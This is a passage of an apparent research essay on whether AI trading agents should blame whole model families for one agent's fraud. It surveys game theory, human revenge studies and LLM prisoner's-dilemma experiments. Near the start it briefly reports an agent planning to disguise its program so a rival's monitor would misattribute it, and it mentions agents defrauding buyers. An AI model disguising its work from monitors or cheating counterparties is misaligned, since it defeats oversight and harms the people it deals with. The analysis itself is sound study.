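The value of c also depends on which group the shop is considering. If the seller's operator told it to exploit buyers, c is high for other agents with the same operator and low for GPT agents in general. This is a serious possibility, because a change of instructions more than doubled the share of dishonest sales in BazaarBench. Kundu and colleagues point out that an exact copy needs the same base model, instructions, surrounding software and quantization (the numerical precision at which a system stores its weights). Two sellers with different owners will rarely share all four.

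Labels can also be false. During the fight over the program, one agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its own Rust version report itself as "typescript", so that a rival's monitoring program would mistake it for the rival's work. Suppose each seller's stated model is right only 70 per cent of the time. The chance that both sellers run on GPT is then 49 per cent, which cuts an initial c of 0.8 to about 0.39 and the risk from the second seller from 81 to 42 per cent. Labels may also become less reliable once buyers act on them, because a cheat has a strong reason to drop a name that loses it sales, while an honest seller may see no need to.

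An agent that avoids a group never sees an honest sale that could correct its opinion. With c at 0.8, buying one more phone from a GPT seller has an expected loss of about $151. There is also a 19 per cent chance that the seller delivers, which would show that GPT sellers are not all cheats. Every later purchase from a new GPT seller would then be worth $47 on average. The extra purchase is worth the risk only if the shop expects to make at least 17 of these later purchases. A shop that expects fewer does better to avoid GPT sellers permanently, and it will go on believing that they are probably all cheats.

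If Gemini sellers offer the same phone at the same price with a 5 per cent risk, the shop has no reason to test GPT sellers, because at best it would learn that they are no worse. Avoiding them does the shop no harm, but honest GPT sellers lose its business. If every buyer reasons this way, nobody buys from GPT sellers, so they can't build a record of honest sales. Suspicion can therefore persist even if nobody holds a grudge or reasons badly. A $20 purchase would be a cheaper test, but a clever cheat would deliver the small item and keep the money for the large one.

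### Fear of a feud and policing from within

Even if one fraud were no evidence about the next seller, there might still be a reason to hold it against the group. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin built the classic model of this in 1996 to explain how neighbouring ethnic groups cooperate. Members of two groups meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. They know how members of their own group have behaved, but they cannot tell members of the other group apart.

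Peace can then rest on either of two equilibria, meaning sets of expectations under which nobody gains by being the only one to behave differently. In what Fearon and Laitin call a spiral equilibrium, everybody expects a dispute between two individuals to spread rapidly to both groups, and fear of this keeps people honest. In an in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the culprit's own group to find and punish the culprit. Fearon and Laitin found examples of both.

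The payoffs used so far, which are not from their paper, give a rough idea of the conditions for each. If one offence ends cooperation between the groups for good, the calculation is the same as for grim trigger, so fear of a spiral sustains cooperation only if each agent expects at least one more dealing with the other group.

Policing depends on group members dealing with each other. Suppose the culprit's next partner from its own group cheats it, and the culprit has to cooperate regardless. The culprit then gets 0 points instead of 3. This loss offsets the 2 points it gained by cheating if the chance of being caught and punished is at least two thirds. The partner gets 5 points instead of 3, so it has a reason to carry out the punishment. But someone in the group must be able to identify the culprit and deal with it again.

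The two arrangements also differ in how much damage a mistake does. If 100 cross-group dealings take place in each round, one in 1,000 goes wrong by accident, and any failure sets off a permanent spiral, the peace lasts about ten rounds on average. Under policing, one unlucky agent loses 3 points after such an accident and the two groups carry on trading. Policing is therefore a much safer basis for peace, provided that the victim's side believes the punishment will happen. If that side cannot see the other group's internal affairs, it cannot tell whether the group punishes its cheats or protects them.

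The spiral equilibrium is the strongest case for group-level attribution, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. But the threat works only if everybody knows in advance that agents will hold offences against whole groups. Without that knowledge, group-level attribution causes feuds without deterring offences.

### Strangers with replaceable names

Cooperation can survive even when agents recognise neither individuals nor groups. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can sustain cooperation when each member knows only its own experience. The mechanism is contagion, in which a player that meets a defection starts defecting against all future partners, and each of them then does the same (Deb and González-Díaz, 2019). A player that foresees this collapse of cooperation has a reason not to defect first.

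In a market of 100 agents paired at random each round, the number of cheats can at most double per round, so one fraud takes at least seven rounds to reach everybody. The original cheat has only a 1 in 99 chance of meeting its victim again in the next round, so the threat is weak unless the cheat cares about the fairly distant future. The victim also may not want to join the punishment, since it could slow the collapse by continuing to cooperate. In 1994, the economist Glenn Ellison solved this problem with a random signal, visible to all players, that sometimes ends the punishment and returns everybody to cooperation. If players are patient enough, the probability that punishment continues can be set high enough to deter cheating but low enough that victims still punish.

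Under contagion, an agent that has been cheated blames everybody, so the repair shop would cheat Claude and Gemini sellers as readily as GPT sellers. Kandori also found that labels such as a reputation or a membership let a community sustain a much wider range of cooperative arrangements. The question for AI agents is then whether such labels stay attached to them.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when players can change their names. In their model, strangers are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each can see everything its partner has done under its present name. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point, mutual defection gives 0, and cheating a cooperator gives the cheat 2 and the victim −1. If names are permanent, punishing a cheat once is enough. The cheat gains 1 extra point by cheating, but then gets −1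 instead of 1 in the next round, a loss of 2. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if the cheat has at least an even chance of playing that next round.

If players can change names freely, one who cheats can come back as a newcomer. In theory, everyone could deter cheating by defecting forever after any defection, but then a single malicious player or typing error would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that once a few such players or errors exist, no equilibrium can bring substantially more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting bad treatment from established players for a while. A player who changes names then has to go through that treatment again, which makes keeping an old name worthwhile.

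The dues are a form of group-level attribution, with newcomers as the group. Honest newcomers owe them because other newcomers may be cheats that have changed their names. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, a supposed 15-year-old named Kim spent months deceiving an online support group of about 400 parents of premature babies. Afterwards many members stopped posting, the group began checking people's identities, and the suspicion put off some genuine newcomers.

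A person can change names with a few keystrokes, and an operator can start a new agent instance just as easily. Friedman and Resnick consider two ways to avoid imposing dues on newcomers: an entry fee for each name, which keeps out people who cannot afford it, and an anonymous identifier that each person can obtain only once. Without such a measure, an instance has almost no reputation to lose. Its model family and provider do have reputations to lose, which is the best argument for aiming the threat at them. Whether that works depends on who is harmed by the group's bad reputation and whether they can do anything about it.

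### Does a bad group name deter anyone?

Masuda (2012), in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation*, gives the more hopeful answer. In his model, players decide whether to give up some of their own payoff to help another player. They judge members of their own group by personal reputation and outsiders by a single reputation for the whole group. A social norm determines which acts earn a good or bad reputation, and players can apply different norms inside and outside the group. Masuda checked all 65,536 combinations of norms and rules of behaviour. Under one set of assumptions about possible invaders, he found 270 combinations that were stable and in which everybody helped members of their own group.

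In some of Masuda's cooperative outcomes players helped everybody, while in others they helped outsiders half the time or never. Full cooperation depended on something very close to in-group policing. Players rated a member of their own group lower for wronging outsiders with a good reputation, because the offence would have damaged the group's reputation even though it did them no direct harm. When Masuda required everybody to apply the same norm inside and outside the group, full cooperation was the only cooperative outcome left.

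All of these outcomes require that the benefit of help, multiplied by the share of dealings within the group, exceed what the helper gives up. If help is worth three times what the helper gives up, more than a third of an agent's dealings must be with its own group. The share matters because a cheat loses its personal standing only among its own kind. A human village would easily meet the condition, but GPT sellers in a marketplace might not, because they sell to buyers and have little reason to deal with one another.

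Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues (2024) are less optimistic in *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* In their model, players judge both their own group and the other by the behaviour of one randomly chosen member. They use this stereotype with probability p, and otherwise give up a small part of their payoff to look up the individual's own reputation. If everybody bases their decisions on reputation, stereotypes can even raise cooperation when they are more widely shared than individual reputations, because players who agree about who is good have fewer misunderstandings.

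The result changes when some players can ignore reputations. When help was worth three times its cost and all reputations were public, players who used stereotypes at least two thirds of the time could not keep out constant defectors, and universal defection was the only stable outcome. Players had little reason to behave well because their own conduct hardly affected how others treated them. Stewart and Raihani's model has the same weakness. In Wei and colleagues' model, stereotyping makes more cooperative strategies stable, but it does not help any of them against constant defectors.

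Masuda's results differ from those of Kawakatsu and colleagues largely because Masuda's players keep a personal record of each fellow group member, including how it treats outsiders, so a member that cheats faces the consequences itself. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, heavy stereotypers keep no such record of anybody. A bad group reputation can therefore deter cheating if somebody inside the group keeps records of individual members and acts on them. Otherwise, honest members are punished too and cheating becomes more attractive.

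Agents may also keep judging others by group after it stops being useful. In one version of Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, players who already relied on stereotypes kept using them as the cost of looking up individual reputations fell, even when the population would have done better without them. They stopped only when that cost fell below about a third of the cost of helping, and stereotype use then dropped suddenly from about 85 per cent to zero. Reliable identifiers for agents might therefore have little effect at first in a market where buyers already sort sellers by model family.

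*Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models players who regard a group as good if at least a given share of its members have good reputations. A moderate threshold supported cooperation best. With a very strict threshold, almost every group counted as bad, and several of the eight norms tested treat defecting against a bad group as justified. When the required share was 90 per cent, four of the norms gave good reputations to more than 70 per cent of the players who always defected. A market that condemned a whole model family over a few frauds might likewise give dishonest buyers an excuse to cheat that family's agents.

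### Can the provider act as the policing group?

GPT sellers with different owners are badly placed to police one another because they compete, rarely meet, and cannot see one another's records. Their provider is better placed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, note that the threat of exclusion works well in small groups whose members can observe one another accurately, while large groups, which know less about past behaviour, may have to fall back on contagion. A provider can make a large group resemble a small one because it can often see what its agents did, and because each agent needs its services in every dealing, not just in those with agents of its own kind. A provider also has a reputation to protect and is harder to replace than an instance, which an operator can replace in seconds.

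Policing by a provider would still differ from what Fearon and Laitin described. Shutting down one instance deters nothing if that instance has no stake in its own future and its operator can start another. The provider would have to act on whoever could have prevented the fraud, for example by closing the account of an operator that ordered it. If the model is at fault, the remedy is to correct it, which changes every copy at once, something no human group can do with its members. But a company that has released its weights publicly cannot withdraw them, and a company that serves another developer's model may not be able to retrain it.

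It is less clear why a provider would correct the fault. Suppose it earns $1 on each sale its agents make, and the correction would cost $1 million. The correction would be worthwhile only if a boycott threatened more than a million sales, which would require a great many buyers to act on frauds they did not suffer. That behaviour can also feed a feud, as in the example of the ten buyers with a shared memory, where it raised the multiplication factor from 0.8 to 8.

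Whether the conflict spreads depends on how the other side responds to the boycott. It spreads if the sellers' agents retaliate by cheating Claude buyers, but ends if the provider removes the fault instead. To do that, the provider has to know why it is losing sales. It could learn this from a complaint that identifies the transaction, whereas a thousand silent refusals would look like a fall in demand. Buyers also have to find out that the fault is gone, or they will keep avoiding a product that has been fixed.

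### Is it fair to the honest seller?

The usual objection to collective punishment is that it makes people suffer for something they didn't do and couldn't have prevented. Whether an AI agent can suffer an injustice is disputed, but the second GPT seller's owner loses a sale because a stranger's agent committed fraud. That owner didn't choose the first seller, had no control over it and may not know it exists.

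A buyer acting on evidence can reply that it is declining a bad risk and not punishing anyone, much as an insurer charges young drivers more without accusing any of them of bad driving. This reply is fair when c is 0.8 and the risk is 81 per cent, but much weaker when c is 0.1, because the buyer would then be turning away an honest seller more than 85 per cent of the time. The reply also requires the buyer to consider evidence about the individual seller where it exists. If a seller can prove it has already shipped the phone, a buyer that still refuses is no longer acting on risk.

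Deterrence needs a different defence because it is meant to impose a loss on the group. The defence is that responsibility should fall on whoever could have prevented the offence, which is sometimes not the agent that committed it. A provider that knowingly sells a model that breaks agreements when it gets a better offer shares responsibility for those breaches. An owner who only rents the model has much less control, although they could switch providers. Refusing a provider's customers to put pressure on the provider is therefore a crude method, justified only where no more direct one exists.

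The fairness of the threat also affects whether it works. Sellers who gain nothing by being honest may as well cheat, as they do in the model of Kawakatsu and colleagues. And if GPT sellers could never win back the shop's business by behaving well, their provider would gain nothing by correcting the fault.

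## Do people take revenge on uninvolved members of an offender's group?

People sometimes punish members of an offender's group who had no part in the offence, even when this cannot protect the punishers or deter anyone. *Interventions highlighting hypocrisy reduce collective blame of Muslims* (2021) reports that in the United States, each terrorist attack by Muslims has led to talk blaming all Muslims and a sharp rise in hate crimes against them.

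Such events don't show people's motives. Shayo and Zussman found that shortly after terrorist incidents, Israeli judges were more likely to rule for Israeli plaintiffs against Arab defendants, and Arab judges were more likely to rule for Arabs. This could be revenge, but as Hugh-Jones and Leroch (2013) point out in *Reciprocity towards Groups*, the judges may have been favouring their own side rather than punishing the other. People can also join in out of fear. Hugh-Jones and Leroch quote an eyewitness to the Rwandan genocide who estimated that 40 per cent killed enthusiastically, 20 per cent killed reluctantly and 30 per cent had no choice.

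### How a fight between two people becomes a fight between groups

In *Vicarious Retribution* (2006), Lickel and colleagues tried to explain why people retaliate for an attack on someone else by targeting people who had no part in it, as when someone whose friend was beaten up by a member of a rival group goes after other members of that group. In their account, the first step is identification. People who see a group as an important part of who they are take an attack on a fellow member personally. They feel angry on the victim's behalf, worry about the group's standing and may think that loyalty requires them to respond.

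This gives them a motive for revenge, but their target depends on how they see the beating. They will blame only the attacker if they see it as a private quarrel. But if they see it as something the rival group did to their group, they may also blame members who took no part, say for encouraging the attacker or failing to stop him.

How far the blame spreads depends on how unified the rival group looks, a quality psychologists call entitativity. *Why we sometimes punish the innocent* describes highly entitative groups as ones whose members seem to interact a lot, share goals, care about belonging and resemble one another. Outsiders expect members of such groups to behave alike and may treat them as interchangeable, so that retaliating against any of them seems as good as retaliating against the attacker. Lickel and colleagues also say that the groups' power matters. A close-knit rival looks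 better able to hit back, which may deter some avengers.

*Any of Them Will Do*, by Vasquez, Welborne and colleagues, describes a 2008 study by Stenstrom and colleagues in which people who saw the offending group as more unified were more likely to think that its uninvolved members shared the blame and deserved punishment. People who identified strongly with the injured group were angrier and also saw the other group as more unified. Anger, perceived unity and blame may therefore reinforce one another, with anger making the other group seem more unified.

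The offender in the experiment was a political analyst, and Stenstrom and colleagues made his group seem more unified by describing him as tightly affiliated with a presidential campaign. This is a weakness because, as Hugh-Jones and colleagues point out, it may be quite reasonable to hold a campaign accountable for someone who works closely with it.

Vasquez and colleagues asked the question more directly in a study of 358 pupils aged 11 to 16 in parts of London with gang problems. The pupils imagined that a rival group had attacked a friend and that they could not find the attacker. They then rated, from 1 to 5, whether they would "get payback" on any other member of the group. The average was about 2.5, slightly on the unwilling side. Gang members were more willing, especially if they identified strongly with their gang and saw the rivals as unified. Across the whole sample, identification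 no longer predicted willingness once Vasquez and colleagues accounted for the rivals' perceived unity.

These answers were about an imagined attack, and a history of fighting could itself make rivals look unified. But Vasquez and colleagues also describe a real feud, in a town with no earlier gang problem, in which attackers killed a man because they wrongly believed he belonged to the rival gang.

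### Who passes a betrayal on?

In the trust game that Hugh-Jones and colleagues used, a sender starts with 150 tokens and passes any number of them to a receiver. The tokens triple on the way, and the receiver returns as many as they like. Both players later divide 70 tokens between members of other teams, at no cost to themselves.

Senders gave about 17 tokens more to a partner who had returned everything than to one who had returned nothing. When they dealt with the partner's teammate instead, the difference was about 9 tokens, or 54 per cent as large. Receivers also rewarded generous senders and punished stingy ones, with a difference of about 21 tokens, but the difference in how they treated the senders' teammates was only about 1 token, which could easily be chance.

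Hugh-Jones and colleagues suggest that the receiver's act shows intent more clearly. A sender who passes on little may just be cautious, but a receiver who keeps everything has knowingly taken advantage of someone's trust. People may assume that the receiver's teammates have the same bad intentions. If so, a seller that takes the money and ships nothing would damage its group's reputation, but one that refuses to sell on credit would not.

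The 54 per cent figure is very uncertain. The estimate of 9 tokens has a standard error of 4.5, so the true effect could be close to zero or about as large as direct reciprocity. The experiment also doesn't show whether senders were punishing the teammates of selfish partners or rewarding the teammates of generous ones.

Hugh-Jones and Leroch had earlier looked for the same behaviour after a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In their first experiment, 180 people in Jena belonged to a red, green or blue group and played with a partner from another group. They then decided how much money went to other members of the partner's group and to members of the third, uninvolved group. In one choice, a player could accept €2 while the other person got €5, or give up €1 to cut the other person's share to €2.

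Most people left the money alone. Of the 64 whose partner had defected, five paid to hurt only the partner's group and two paid to hurt only the uninvolved group. Of the 116 whose partner had cooperated, one paid to hurt only the partner's group and eight paid to hurt only the uninvolved group. This difference is statistically significant but is based on the choices of only 16 people. It also disappeared when the player was ahead and could pay €1 to cut the other person's share from €3 to nothing.

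The second experiment, with 172 people at the University of Warwick, allowed finer choices. In a punishment game, the player had £4 and the other person had £9, and each £1 the player spent destroyed £3 of the other's money. In a dictator-style game, the player could take any part of the other person's £10. People who had cooperated and been cheated punished the partner's group more than the uninvolved group, although the difference was significant only after Hugh-Jones and Leroch controlled for factors such as gender and group colour. They found no such difference in the dictator-style game.

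Oddly, people would pay for revenge but not take it when it was profitable. This may be because most players in the taking game took either half the money or all of it, and those who already took everything from strangers could not take more from an enemy.

Only players who had cooperated themselves held the defection against the partner's group. Their behavior in an earlier anonymous game did not predict who would do this, so it was not explained by a general tendency to cooperate. Identification with their own group did not predict it either. This is compatible with Lickel and colleagues' theory, which uses identification to explain why people who were not harmed themselves would care, whereas these players had just been cheated and already had a reason to care.

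In a later experiment, the same two researchers found that people passed harm or help on to the rest of a player's group only when one group seemed unfairly advantaged. Watching a player harm or help somebody else had no overall effect on how people treated that player's group. This is reassuring, because bystanders who join in can turn a small quarrel into a large one, as in the example of the ten buyers with a shared memory. However, laboratory groups that have existed for under an hour may not inspire the loyalty that makes people avenge one another.

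Together, the experiments suggest that people are more likely to hold a deliberate breach of trust against the offender's group than meanness or mutual cheating, but that even after such a breach, most people do not retaliate against uninvolved members. The effects are small, so some of the differences between games may be due to chance.

### Sending the offender a message

*What makes displaced revenge taste sweet* (Gollwitzer et al., 2018) reports three studies of revenge on uninvolved members of an offender's group. People were more inclined to take such revenge when the group was unified, because they expected the original offender to get the message. Revenge satisfied them if the group still existed in its original form, but not if the offender had left or the group had dissolved. It satisfied them most when both the offender and the person they punished understood the reason for it.

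The large effect of the offender's departure suggests that people did not simply believe every member deserved to suffer. In *Revenge tastes sweet*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Gollwitzer, Sjöström also found that revenge was most satisfying when the group's members both interacted closely and looked alike. In such a group, news of the punishment is likely to reach the offender. But people who took revenge on a member of a unified group did not regret it any less, so they may have had doubts even while it satisfied them.

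### Revenge without blame in baseball

Baseball pitchers sometimes deliberately hit an opposing batter with the ball, which can break bones. The batter's team often retaliates by hitting a teammate of the offending pitcher. In *Revenge without responsibility?*, Cushman, Durwin and Lively asked fans outside stadiums in Boston and New York whether this retaliation was morally acceptable.

| Whom the retaliating pitcher hits | Fans who found it acceptable |
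|---|---|
| A player from an uninvolved third team | 19% |
| A teammate of the offender, in a game between two other teams | 44% in one survey, 39% in another |
| The offender himself | 70% |
| A teammate of the offender, to avenge the fan's own team | 67% |
| A player on the fan's own team, for a teammate's offence | 43% |

Fans preferred to see the offender punished, but many accepted hitting one of the offender's teammates instead. Few accepted hitting a player from a third team, so they were not simply enjoying the violence. More accepted hitting a teammate when their own team was taking revenge, which fits the idea that identifying with the victim matters.

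Cushman and colleagues then asked 131 fans online whether the teammate was morally responsible for the original offence. Among the 80 who approved of hitting him, 25 per cent held him responsible and 70 per cent did not. Most of those who approved therefore thought it acceptable to hit a man they considered innocent, and a belief in collective guilt does not explain their approval.

Among fans who judged the retaliation first, those who approved of hitting the teammate were more likely to hold him responsible. The two judgments were almost unrelated among fans who considered his responsibility first. Some people may decide that revenge is acceptable and only then find a reason to blame its target.

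This seems to conflict with the finding by Stenstrom and colleagues that people do blame uninvolved members. Cushman and colleagues think the studies measured different things. People may punish accomplices who contributed to an offence, or fine a company as a whole, and still believe that each party answers for its own conduct. Hitting a teammate merely because he is a teammate is harder to reconcile with that belief. Cushman and colleagues suggest that fans may accept it as a practical necessity between fierce rivals, or because it is an unwritten rule of the game. Both explanations remain open, since the surveys did not test whether fans cared about honour or deterrence.

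### Does the retaliation escalate?

Zhang, Chan and Bottom (2021), in *Relational Aspects of Vicarious Retribution*, analysed two decades of professional baseball, tracking which team still had a motive to retaliate as each game went on. Retaliation within a game rarely went beyond a first exchange, even when a motive for more remained. Pitchers were more likely to avenge teammates with whom they had certain ties, and less likely to retaliate against opposing batters they had ties to.

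The multiplication factor described earlier therefore soon falls below one within a game. This may be partly because the custom itself limits retaliation. One player quoted by Cushman and colleagues explained that if the other team hits your third batter, you hit theirs, not somebody more or less valuable. Baseball also has umpires who can send players off and a league that can suspend them, while two groups of trading agents might have neither. The result also doesn't cover grudges that teams carry into later games.

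Societies with blood feuds have also found ways to end them. Hugh-Jones and colleagues write that clans in Montenegro could bring a feud before a "Court of Good Men". Vasquez and colleagues note that such revenge is more common where no central authority can settle disputes. Gangs are in a similar position, they add, because they cannot realistically ask the police to recover money from a drug deal.

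Rewards can instead increase attacks between groups. Abbink and Herrmann ran a ten-round "vendetta game" in which members of two groups could pay to destroy the other group's money. Hugh-Jones and Leroch report that people did this about 13 per cent of the time, but about 40 per cent of the time when they were offered a purely symbolic reward. Attacks were also more common after the other group had attacked in the previous round. But the targets included the original attackers, so the game can't show how much of the retaliation was aimed at bystanders.

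### How often do people harm another group unprovoked?

Some evolutionary theorists argue that humans evolved a joint tendency to help their own group and harm other groups, called parochial altruism. If they are right, an offence would only give people an excuse for hostility they already had. *Parochial reciprocity* (Columbus, Thielmann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people instead mainly attack groups that have harmed their own group or that they expect to harm it.

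The participants were 973 supporters of the US Democratic Party, and Republicans were the other group. Each participant played in a team of three and divided 100 units of money among three options. They could keep a unit, spend it to give half a unit to each member of their own team, or spend it to give their team the same benefit and also take half a unit from each of the three Republicans. Participants could therefore always help their own team without harming the Republicans.

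On average, people kept 44 units, spent 36 on help alone and spent 19 on help that also did harm. Each participant decided twice, once assuming the Republicans' attacks would take effect and once assuming they would not. Spending on harm fell from 22.5 units to 16.6 when the Republicans could do no damage. People who expected more harm from the Republicans also did more harm themselves when under threat, but this expectation made no clear difference when there was no threat.

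People who cared more about fellow Democrats were no more likely to harm Republicans, and tended to care more about them too. This is evidence against parochial altruism. The remaining 16.6 units are also difficult to explain as self-defence, since the Republicans could not hurt anyone. An earlier experiment by Böhm and colleagues found no such leftover harm, but in that experiment the other group made no decision. In the newer experiment, Republicans could still try to do harm, and participants may have been responding to their intentions.

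Democrats' expectations about their own side mattered most. Those who expected fellow Democrats to do little harm spent about 12.5 units on doing harm, while those who expected them to do a lot spent 26.6. Expectations about Republicans made less difference, even under threat, with spending going only from about 20 to 25 units. People may have been following what they took to be their side's norm, or they may have assumed that others would act as they did.

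Fear of a feud can also lead groups to discourage their own members from carrying out revenge attacks. Columbus and colleagues describe how, among the Waorani of Ecuador, people were reluctant to live with the fiercest warriors because they feared return raids.

### Which of these causes could AI agents share?

Anger is the least certain. A language model can write an angry message, but that doesn't show that it feels anything or that anger drives its later choices. A fight also doesn't require anger, since conflicting orders and mistaken suspicion are enough to explain much of Anthropic's three-way fight.

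Revenge meant to defend honour or send the offender a message depends on somebody remembering. A gang member who backs down may suffer for it for years, whereas an agent instance that forgets everything after each session has little personal standing to defend. By the time the repair shop's agent refuses the second GPT seller, the first may no longer exist, and the second has no obvious way to tell it the reason for the refusal. People found displaced revenge unsatisfying under much the same conditions. An operator could restore the motive for revenge by giving agents lasting memories and telling them to build a reputation for toughness.

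An agent can draw inferences about a group without emotion, and the similarity between copies of one model gives those inferences some basis. But similarity is only part of what makes a group look unified. Close contact and common goals also matter, and competing GPT sellers may lack both. An agent that has learned from people to treat a shared name as a sign of shared purpose would overestimate how much these sellers have in common.

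Learned norms are the other likely cause. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many feuds, boycotts and calls for loyalty, as well as arguments against punishing the innocent. They could reproduce the custom of retaliating against a group without the motives behind it, much as baseball fans can endorse hitting an offender's teammate whom they don't blame. Agents could also pick up a norm from instructions and shared notes. If they follow their own side as the Democrats in the experiment seemed to, a note that other Claude buyers are refusing GPT sellers might influence the shop's agent more than the original fraud did.

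This kind of revenge by AI agents may be milder than human revenge but harder to end. A person who wants to send a message has a reason to stop once the offender has understood it, but an agent that follows a rule against GPT sellers will go on refusing them until somebody changes the rule or new evidence outweighs it.

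## How do language-model agents respond to an agent that has wronged them?

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known early experiment on this question, in which GPT-4 and other models of its generation played the prisoner's dilemma and similar games. Once the other player had defected, GPT-4 defected in every remaining round, as in the grim trigger strategy, even if the other player went straight back to cooperating. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) cites this work among the evidence that models, like people, find trust hard to restore after a betrayal.

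GPT-4 is now several generations old. Later models range from almost as strict to so lenient that cheating them pays.

### How quickly do models forgive?

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Six of the tournaments began with 24 players: two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten simple programs, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Every player played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against every other. Strategies then gained or lost copies depending on how well they scored, and the new population played again, for five phases in all. Before each move, a language model read the payoffs, the chance that the match would end and the recent moves, and wrote a short explanation of its choice.

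The seventh tournament put three models (Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in a population with a random player and a program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. The middle columns of the table show how often each model cooperated in the round after a defection.

| Model | After the other player cheated it | After it cheated the other player | After both defected | Rounds until both cooperate again |
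|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 40% | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 16% | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 15% | 49 |

The last column is calculated from these rates rather than measured in the tournament. It shows how long two copies of the same model would take, on average, to recover from one defection if they considered only the previous round. Matches lasted about ten rounds on average, so two Gemini players would usually not recover before the match ended. Recovery depends as much on the offender as on the victim. GPT-4o mini forgave nearly half the time, but after defecting against a cooperator, it defected again about two-thirds of the time.

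Claude is lenient enough that a player could gain slightly by always defecting. Claude would cooperate with that player about half the time, so the player would average 3.06 points per round, compared with the 3 points it could get by cooperating.

How often the models forgive also depends on the other players in the population. Among the simple programs, with the same 10 per cent chance of a match ending after each round, the OpenAI model forgave 15.5 per cent of the time and Gemini 3.4 per cent. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept putting a random player back into the population, these rates rose to 23.4 and 11 per cent. This fits the theory of generous strategies, in which more forgiveness is better when some defections are not deliberate, although a random player is a much worse partner than one that makes an occasional mistake.

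An agent that rarely forgives is not always retaliating. When each match had a 75 per cent chance of ending after every round, Gemini never cooperated after being cheated, but it cooperated in only 2.2 per cent of its moves overall. It defected against every opponent because the match was likely to end soon.

Payne and Alloui-Cros also looked at the reasons the models gave. Two language models read a tenth of the explanations and recorded whether each one included an idea of what the opponent was doing. The next table shows how often a model defected when its opponent had just done so.

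| Model | Explanation considers the opponent's strategy | Explanation does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.6% | 84.9% |
| OpenAI's model | 76.2% | 0% |

Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that thinking about the opponent allows the OpenAI model to punish it. That may be too strong. The figure of zero rests on only about 23 explanations, and a model that has decided to retaliate is likely to mention what the other player did. Both models were also slightly less likely to consider the opponent's strategy after a defection than after cooperation, whereas people tend to wonder what a betrayal meant.

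### Punishing a traitor or giving up on one

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player that stops cooperating protects itself and hurts the other player with the same move. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) used a game that separates these effects. Four players each announce one word and then choose to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunt stag, each gets 10 points. A player that hunts hare gets 3 points whatever the others do, and a player that hunts stag gets nothing if anyone else hunts hare.

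In 20 games of five rounds, one player always announced "stag" and then hunted hare. Nearly all the other players hunted stag in the first round, but only 43 per cent did in the second and 38 per cent in the fifth. El Mir and colleagues found that Mixtral and DeepSeek gave up on stag for good after the first betrayal in every game of the original experiment, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 games and Llama in 3 of 13. The models that gave up earned an average of 2.42 points per round, and those that persisted earned 0.45.

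Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest model tested, gave up on cooperating in all 17 of its games in one group of four, but in only 8 of 14 in a group of six. GPT-4o counted as a permanent defector in groups of four but as a persistent cooperator in groups of five and six. It also sometimes hunted hare in the first round, before any other agent had betrayed it, and El Mir and colleagues counted these games as permanent defections too.

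Hunting hare does not lower the traitor's payoff, so it is closer to avoidance than to revenge. It was also the right choice, since the traitor never reformed and nobody could earn anything by hunting stag. The experiment therefore shows which models stop cooperating with a persistent traitor, but not whether they would have cooperated again with one that reformed. When the traitor broke its word only half the time, cooperation fell more slowly, to 48 per cent by the last round.

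Some models barely react to betrayal. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) had five small open models play 30 rounds against programs that were either generous or designed to exploit cooperation. It compared how often each model cooperated after being cheated with how often it did so after mutual cooperation. For Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem before answering), the rate was 93 percentage points lower after being cheated. For two other reasoning models, it was 47 and 9 points lower. Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, cooperated more after being cheated, by 28 points.

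Qwen's written reasoning suggests a short-term focus rather than a grudge. It often calculated the expected payoff of a single round, found that defecting had the higher payoff, and ignored how its move would affect the next round. When Jung and colleagues added a sentence saying that the best move in one round may not give the highest total, Qwen cooperated much more steadily with generous opponents but still stopped cooperating almost as quickly after a betrayal.

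Another experiment tested whether a few patient agents could keep a group cooperating. Five copies of a model played one another in pairs, without knowing which copy they were facing. Two of the five were instructed to treat occasional defections as mistakes, punish them briefly and then try cooperating again, which is roughly a generous strategy. Among the three copies without these instructions, cooperation was 14 points higher for Qwen and 12 points higher for DeepSeek than in groups with no patient agents, but 9 points lower for Gemma and about 12 points lower for Llama. Patience may therefore calm some models and encourage others to defect. The patient agents themselves cooperated between 4 and 24 points less in these mixed groups than in groups where all five had the instructions.

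### Mistaking a retaliator for a cheat

A conflict can also continue because the victim misjudges its opponent. Das and Dube studied a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model over 250 games of 30 rounds each. They showed it only the ten most recent rounds and didn't tell it what kind of opponent it faced. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, they stopped it and measured which kind of opponent it inferred and which move it favored.

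The best policy against tit-for-tat is to cooperate, and the model tended to do so when it recognised the opponent. But it misidentified the opponent in almost half of these rounds. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects, and kept defecting in response. In 94.6 per cent of the rounds where it misidentified the opponent, it had considered the right answer earlier in its reasoning and then dropped it. Its confidence grew as the game went on, whether or not it was right.

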